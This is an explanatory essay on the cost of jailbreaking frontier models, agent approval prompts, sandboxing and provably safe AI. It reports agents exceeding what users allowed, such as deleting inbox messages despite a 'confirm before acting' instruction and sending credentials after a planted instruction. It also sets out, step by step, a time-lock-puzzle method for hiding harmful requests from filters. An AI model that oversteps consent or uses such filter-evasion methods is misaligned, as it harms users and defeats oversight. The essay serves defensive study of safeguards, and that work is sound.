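OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to closer automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a programme for verified professionals, or suspend the account. Businesses that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. With Astra, OpenAI also made the model itself refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

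Bans can make each success much more expensive. In the earlier example, attempts cost ten cents each and a success cost $100. If half of all attempts lead to a ban and a replacement account costs $20, each attempt costs $10.10 on average and a success costs about $10,100. OpenAI makes a similar argument about biological weapons. It expects a would-be attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about one reply slipping through and relies on frequent refusals and bans to wear the person down.

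Patching forces attackers to keep spending money on new jailbreaks. A jailbreak that costs $5,000 to find and works for a year costs the attacker about $14 a day. If the company blocks it within a week, the cost rises to over $700 a day. Patching quickly therefore matters as much as making safeguards hard to break, and companies now organize their work to do it. OpenAI says it runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme and retests new models against old jailbreaks. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

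Anthropic has also drafted a scale for deciding which jailbreaks are urgent. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A shared scale would help settle arguments like the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

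Defenders have to spend heavily to find jailbreaks before attackers do. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. With the safeguards running, the best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of CyberGym tasks, and on none after further fixes. That result covers only one jailbreak and does not show how many others remain.

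### What it costs to break these safeguards now

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the most detailed comparison of prices. In July 2026 its researchers tested the main models of four companies on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were for dangerous technical details, and the other half were more general but plainly malicious.

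The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,000 combinations that a program chose at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 requests and then on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

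| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding the first, outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

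The first cost column divides FAR.AI's spending in the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, which gives the widely reported result that two models were jailbroken for under $300 each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying announcement, puts the figure at $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. The last column estimates, for each domain, what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay. It corrects for jailbreaks that are minor variations on the same idea and assumes that the attacker tests each candidate cheaply before paying for a full trial. An attacker who skipped the cheap test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

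All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They include the model's usage fees but not labour or lost accounts, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, so the real cost could be slightly higher or far higher. When all *n* random trials fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and FAR.AI converted that limit into dollars. The bound therefore depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried.

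FAR.AI's cost estimates record no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but the automated graders performed worst in biology. They missed about a third of the biology jailbreaks that human reviewers judged successful. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore have scored about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The estimate of a third comes from only 60 examples, mostly from earlier models, so the true error could be smaller.

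FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Its test shows which models fail against a fixed collection of mostly public methods. Adaptive attacks are harder to withstand, and many published defences have failed against them.

Testing a model without attackers can be misleading. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, blocked every harmful request they put to it directly. They then tried three jailbreaks, and each succeeded on almost every request, with success rates between 98% and 100% in every domain. The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. Someone had already shared the quickest on social media to break the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged.

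The UK's AISI measures how hard a system is to attack by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. Its trends report compares two leading models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on the first, because a publicly known attack worked. On the second it took over seven hours and required a new attack, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

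Progress against jailbreaks depended heavily on where companies had invested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful topics. Some recent models from different companies took around five hours, and others took around 30 minutes.

The times taken to find cybersecurity jailbreaks form a separate series. The institute needed six hours, according to The Decoder, to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

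GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test. The results are compatible because the institute's experts are highly skilled and could adapt their methods as they worked. OpenAI also let them see the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and its verdicts in real time, none of which an outside attacker would see. Most attackers would therefore need longer than the experts did, but FAR.AI's result doesn't guarantee that the model would withstand someone equally skilled.

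The hours needed to break a safeguard depend on the attackers' skill as well as the safeguard's strength. Davies warns that attackers have also improved, and he expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated. If a defence becomes twice as hard to break while its testers become twice as good, the measured time stays the same, although a novice using last year's methods faces a much harder task.

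The most recent figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public jailbreaking contests and tests new models with the attacks it collects. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For three models released in November 2026, the rates are:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
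| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, someone asking about biological weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that Gray Swan held that month with 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Under the same assumption, an even chance would take about 231 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra and six on Nemotron. These figures are for single successes, which are easier to get than a universal jailbreak, and they do not account for operators closing accounts.

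Success is also concentrated in a minority of people. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 contest participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models. Only 1,179 succeeded at least once, but they did so more than 157,000 times, an average of 133 each. Friction stopped about three-quarters of the participants and barely slowed some of the rest.

### The cheapest capable model

Differences in how well models resist attack mostly come from engineering. Davies and the UK institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 fixed Grok 4.3's weaknesses in biology but had at least as many universal jailbreaks in every other domain. The two models that held up in FAR.AI's test had received more than a year of work on layered defences, and FAR.AI says other companies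 could copy the methods because they are already public.

An attacker who can choose between models needs to pay only the cost of breaking the cheapest one that can do the job. If one company raises the cost of breaking its model from $14,000 to $1 million, an attacker who is satisfied with Grok 4.5 still pays $58. The company's stronger safeguards protect its own model and deter attackers who use only that model, but they do little to reduce misuse that any leading model could assist. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that every leading model would have to meet. This would raise the lowest cost among hosted models, but not among open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

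Strong safeguards on the best models are still worthwhile because an attacker needs a model "that can do the job". When only one or two well-guarded models have a dangerous ability, the attacker can't switch to a less protected one. AISI calls the time this gives defenders an "adaptation buffer", which lasts until a weakly guarded model gains the same ability.

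## Confirmation prompts and human approval

An AI agent can harm the person it works for by deleting files, leaking passwords or spending money. The usual safeguard is to ask that person for approval first.

When an agent's model proposes an action, such as running a command or making a payment, a program called a harness carries it out. With an approval prompt, the harness first shows the user the proposal and waits. If the user allows the action, the harness performs it and gives the model the result. If the user denies it, the harness sends the denial back to the model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that the model then looks for another way to finish the task.

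The harness has to enforce the pause for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Her instruction was only text that the model might or might not follow. A prompt built into the harness can also come too late. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything.

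Even when a confirmation prompt pauses the action as intended, the pause only helps if the prompt describes the action truthfully and the user understands it. The user also has to be paying attention, which is difficult unless requests are few.

### What the user sees

A command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program. The files to delete are listed in a separate file, which might name temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so even a careful expert who reads only the prompt can't tell whether the command is safe.

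Many users are not experts, yet according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Anthropic considered this workable for Claude Code because most of its users are developers, but not for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work.

Describing actions in plain language does not solve the problem either. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, all described in everyday terms. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Of these participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport unasked, and 35% let it read private messages. Some may have approved these actions because they liked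 the extra help. The study counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, whether or not the participant wanted it.

### How attention fades

People soon stop looking closely at a repeated warning. The brain-scanning study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found a sharp drop in visual processing by the second time people saw a warning, and further drops after that. A warning that kept changing its appearance held their attention better.

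The largest field data come from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and fraudulent sites. When the browser warned that it could not verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% of the time in Chrome. Nearly half of those who dismissed Chrome's identity warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

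False alarms probably explain part of the difference. The malware warnings were almost always right, while a badly configured but harmless site could easily trigger an identity warning. Design may also matter, because Firefox remembered a user's exceptions while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit.

The field results were more encouraging than those of earlier laboratory studies, some of which found that 90% of people clicked through identity warnings on their own bank's site. In one such study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had made them more willing to click through. A warning that is rare and usually right seems to stop most people.

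Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users do not approve everything, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. The high approval rate for permission prompts is also weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands users are asked to approve are safe.

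A better test is to show people something dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This experiment has the same weakness as the browser lab studies: the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

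Attention may also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest tenths of reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the study did not directly measure code quality.

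Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Approving automatically and interrupting when necessary can be a sensible way to supervise, except when the harm is done before anyone notices.

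### A hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful request comes up once every 100 days on average. If the reviewer approves 95% of requests by reflex and judges the rest perfectly, the reviewer catches one harmful request in 20, or about one every 200,000 prompts, which takes five and a half years.

The assumption is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also caught about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. The table applies different catch rates to the same agent. The last row uses the catch rate of the automated check that Anthropic tested on the same commands.

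| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught | Average time between harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 100 days |
| Person who approves 95% by reflex | 5% | 105 days |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 116 days |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | About 900 days |

A reviewer who answers prompts by reflex delays the average harmful action by five days. Few people would keep reading every request properly, because at 30 seconds each this would take 50 minutes a day and turn up something harmful three or four times a year.

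An employer could not detect the problem from the approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of these requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals that contain a serious error, with execution blocked, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Now suppose the agent works without interruption and asks only once, before making a €4,000 payment that can't be refunded. The user can spend two minutes comparing the amount and recipient with the order. The bank can supply both details, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. If the user catches 80% of wrong payments, this prompt is 16 times as likely to stop a harmful action as each of the hundred daily prompts.

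Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful, however. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. For a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, the approval rates were 61% and 32%.

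The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, and 18 actions are too few to show much fatigue. Still, it is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to better decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer.

### Asking less, or not at all

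One way to reduce confirmation prompts is to make more actions reversible. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo mistakes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area for the user to review. Agents completed 99% of routine tasks, the same rate as without the system, and needed less input from users.

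Staging is a hard barrier against losing the original files before the user accepts the changes. The final review, like any other approval, is still friction. Undoing a change cannot make a leaked password secret again, so actions that send data elsewhere need a different safeguard.

Another option is to delegate routine approvals to a classifier. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for many users in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan. Like Anthropic's newer jailbreak classifiers, it has a quick first stage and a slower second stage that checks only what the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into approving something. After the classifier blocks three actions in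 a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

In Anthropic's original tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. For the agent in the example, that is one mistaken block every two and a half days. The two stages also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history.

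A classifier that reads only commands can also make the "make clean" mistake. Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, then gives a model a report of what happened. If the model flags a problem, the system restores the earlier state. On tasks where the harm was hidden in a tool that the command runs, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. The system blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

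These systems improve on a tired reviewer but, like other monitors, they are still friction.

The remaining option is to replace the prompt with a fixed limit. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which lets the agent work freely in one folder but blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. However, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that when the agent tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user can allow it. A careless click can therefore override the limit. Zhong and colleagues found that harnesses often offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely.

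A limit becomes a hard barrier when nobody in the session can grant an exception. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could reach only the folder the user had chosen. No program outside could let it do more. Anthropic recommends such absolute limits where typical users lack the expertise to judge exceptions. The company later moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine because start-up failures had made the product unusable, but the code the agent writes still runs inside. The agent can still damage files in the chosen folder.

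Fixed limits also protect users who have been tricked. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that contained, among ordinary set-up steps, an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes has little basis for flagging this one, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would work against such an attack, such as keeping the credentials where the agent can't access them.

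For payments, the equivalent is a €50 prepaid card that the agent cannot top up. No prompt, however misleading, could make the agent spend €4,000 from it. The agent could not pay a genuine €4,000 invoice either, so the user would have to pay it separately and check it without the card's protection.

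## The case for removing the capability

A payment card capped at €50 limits the loss from an AI agent's bad payment to €50, even if nobody knows why the agent made it. Supporters of hard barriers want the same protection against much greater harms. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares training a model to behave well with education, which reduces crime but does not end it. Permission controls work regardless of what happens inside the model. Cheng notes that societies rely on police and courts to deter theft, but keep nuclear weapons in physical isolation.

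The underlying argument is that a capable optimizer will find any route to its goal that exists. Defenders cannot list every route, so they cannot block them one at a time. Safety must therefore depend on what the system is unable to do.

### What you don't have can't leak

Chemical engineers reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after a large amount of hot cyclohexane escaped. In his 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that engineers should ask why a plant holds so much dangerous material before they add equipment to contain it.

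Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. They keep less of a dangerous substance, use it under milder conditions, or replace it with a safer one. Alarms and valves can break, and managers can switch them off to save money. At Bhopal in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people in 1984, several safety systems were out of service. The plant made the chemical as a step towards a pesticide, and Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential.

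An AI developer can follow Kletz's rule by keeping dangerous documents out of a model's training text, or by building an agent that summarizes email without the ability to send it. Neither measure depends on a monitor working when it is needed. But it is much harder to establish what a model knows than to measure how much of a chemical is in a tank. A pesticide plant also needs some reactive chemicals, so following the rule often means keeping a smaller stock rather than none.

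### Would an optimizer find every route?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) uses logic to argue that any gap in a system's safety is a danger. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a claim has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms. So if a claim has no proof, it must be false in at least one of those situations. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way and a malicious one will use it.

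This conclusion requires axioms that describe the machine completely. If the axioms leave out a fuse that cuts the power, the violation might happen only in a machine without the fuse. There may also be a proof that no one has found. In principle, someone could prove a finite machine safe by checking every state, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The lack of a known proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw.

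Even if a route around a safety mechanism exists, finding it may take more computation than any optimizer has. Anyone who guesses a 256-bit encryption key can read the message, but trying every key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years. Encryption counts as friction because enough guessing would eventually work, yet it is one of the most dependable protections available. Tegmark and Omohundro's own designs rely on cryptographic signatures.

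The premise is more convincing for safeguards on language models, since nobody can make a comparable calculation of the effort needed to find a jailbreak. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) proved, within a mathematical model of prompting, that even if an unwanted behaviour is weakened, some prompt can bring it out as long as it has any chance of appearing. The proof does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, but the UK AI Security Institute's record of finding universal jailbreaks suggests that experts can often find one.

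### Can defenders list the routes?

Developers usually look for dangerous behaviour by testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing cannot provide high confidence that a system is safe when someone is trying to break it. OpenAI's testers evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even give a model a hidden trigger that testers have no practical way to detect.

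Testing also relies on the future resembling the tests. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only in similar conditions. If other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start cutting in front of it, the estimate may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

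Removing a capability can spare defenders from anticipating every attack. If a model runs on a computer with no network connection, defenders do not need to predict which of a million messages might persuade the model to send a file over the network. They still need to be sure that the computer has no connection, including one that somebody forgot about.

Removing a capability still requires someone to decide what is dangerous. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" is incomplete, and therefore favours physical limits that do not depend on software. But someone has to choose those limits too. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider applies similar arguments to containment itself and concludes that complete control of a very advanced AI is unattainable.

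Even with these difficulties, removal is not the only option, because many harms are small enough to repair or slow enough for someone to notice and stop. The argument for hard barriers is strongest when a single breach would be catastrophic, because detecting it afterward would be too late.

### Proving that no attack can succeed

A mathematical proof covers every case, including attacks nobody has thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a stated requirement.

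The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the software and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker. However capable the AI was, it could not get a false proof past a correct checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending these checks to physical equipment. Secure hardware would stop a DNA synthesizer, drone or AI chip from operating without the required proof. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

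They expected AI to make it practical to search for proofs, partly because a long proof often splits into shorter ones. If finding a proof of length 2*n* takes 2²ⁿ steps, finding two proofs of length *n* takes only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, this is about two million steps instead of 1.1 trillion. AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs, so the harder problem now is to state what the proofs should establish.

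Neural networks are a further difficulty. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Tegmark and Omohundro expect networks to be too messy to verify, so they suggest having AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Cheng also favours hard limits but thinks this rewriting would lose the most valuable abilities, because no set of readable rules can capture them. Cheng's main evidence is that the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s were weaker than language models. This shows that people could not write enough good rules by hand, but it leaves open whether AI could.

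Another design avoids the problem by leaving the network unverified. Omohundro describes it in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. The network can compute anything, but a "gatekeeper" stands between it and the outside world. The network must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the requirements, and the gatekeeper blocks any action without a valid proof.

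### How far proofs reach into the physical world

A proof about a system always relies on a description of that system. Engineers have proved properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, but those proofs assume that the hardware behaves as described. For an AI that acts in the world, the description has to include its surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would include how quickly people and vehicles can move, and the specification might require that the car never hit anyone.

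The guarantee can be a probability. If the world model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, Dalrymple and colleagues put the chance that the system stays safe at no less than (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Even a perfect proof therefore gives little assurance over a long period unless the world model is extremely accurate.

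Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. It might establish only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if everything below 50 is safe. People are hard to predict, but a verifier can check that the system is safe for every action they might take.

Proving safety this way works better over short periods. Someone who moves at up to three metres a second can travel at most six metres in two seconds, so a car can plan to stop in time. In ten minutes, the same person could be anywhere within 1.8 kilometres, and the car would have to stay parked if a proof had to allow for all those positions in advance. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can produce models that are both cautious enough to trust and precise enough to be useful.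 Hatfield-Dodds also calls the research programme "vaporware", although it was less than a year old at the time.

DNA synthesis shows that how realistic a hard barrier is depends on its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they meant a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, with a proof that the synthesis machine could make nothing else. That barrier is much more realistic, but people would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and a scientist couldn't make a harmless new sequence until the board approved it.

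Some critics doubt that proofs about the real world would last. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is already accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They acknowledge, as a more practical problem, that the laws of physics alone are not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on details of human cells that scientists have to learn from observation.

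Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try.

Ammann does not claim that the approach is certain to succeed or would solve every AI risk. The essay recommends monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if events depart from the world model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful if someone checks them.

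### Why a weaker filter can fail

Today's language models come without such proofs, and companies put filters around them. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) consider filters that read each prompt before the model does, run much faster than the model, and have no access to its weights. Assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, they prove that there can be a model for which no such filter separates all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

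A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. To make the classic version, someone multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is the remainder after dividing *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ by *n*. Anyone who knows only *n* and *r* has to start with *r* and, *t* times in a row, square the current number and keep the remainder after dividing by *n*. Each squaring uses the previous result, so extra computers do not help.

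The puzzle's maker knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut by dividing 2ᵗ by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), keeping the remainder *e*, and raising *r* to the power *e*. For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77. The slow method takes ten squarings and ends at 16. For the shortcut, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the shortcut takes far less work.

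Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent prompt:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request, using the solution as the key.
2. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle.
3. A program that writes innocent prompts normally makes random choices between words. The attacker makes it use these bits for its choices.
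4. A specially built model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The model can recover the bits because each word carries information about how it was chosen. If four opening words are equally likely, two bits determine which one appears, and anyone who knows the probabilities can read those bits from the word. Ball and colleagues developed a method that also works when the probabilities are uneven.

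No fast filter can block these prompts while accepting ordinary ones. If one could, anyone could use it to tell a disguised puzzle from random bits in much less time than it takes to solve the puzzle. They would feed the bits to the prompt-writing program and see whether the filter blocked the result. But this is impossible, because the puzzle looks random to anyone without time to solve it.

This is a worst-case result. The model in the proof searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and nobody has shown that a commercial model does so. Ball and colleagues respond that an outside body may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter should work for any model. Their theorem is good support for their recommendation to give auditors access to the weights, but it is weaker evidence against a company's filter for its own model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections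 Will Always Have Holes* overstates the result by applying it to every filter-based system.

A small experiment suggests that the underlying weakness is real. Ball and colleagues put 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two open filters that are much smaller than leading models. Llama Guard let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. Encoding the prompts with simple ciphers raised these rates to as much as 88% and 92%.

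The theorem shows that some model could defeat every weak filter, but it does not estimate what an attack on a real system would cost or predict the large price differences that FAR.AI found between models. Those differences matter a great deal to an attacker with a budget.

### Stronger filters and access to internals

A filter with as much computing power as the model can solve the same puzzles, so the theorem about prompts does not apply to it. Reading the model's internal activity may also work and require less computing power, because the puzzle hides the request only until the model solves it, and the model must then process the request to answer. Anthropic's linear probes and OpenAI's activation classifiers already do this. Ball and colleagues, however, conclude that filtering requires both access to internals and computing power comparable to the model's.

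Neither makes a filter certain to work. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) leaves methods that use a model's internal activity out of its analysis because they offer no clear guarantee. A probe estimates whether a request is harmful, and attackers can look for its mistakes as they do with any other classifier.

Filters that check answers may also be unable to recognize harmful ones. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can exist whose harmful answers look the same as safe ones to any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model. In the proof, the answer contains a hidden puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve. The harm appears only when the answer takes effect in the world. Their practical example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer.

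As they acknowledge, filtering is easy when an answer is plainly harmful. A novice needs weapon instructions in a readable form, which a filter can also detect. The result matters more when the effects of advice are hard to foresee, or when a user can spend a week decoding an answer that the filter must classify in a second.

### Meaning, and harm from harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues first argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that filters face an even more basic problem because they have to judge what a text means. They used Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can always determine from a program's code whether the program will behave in a given way.

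No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files. If one could, it could also tell whether any harmless calculation ever finishes. We would add a last line to the calculation that deletes the files, and the checker would predict a deletion only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether a calculation finishes in every case.

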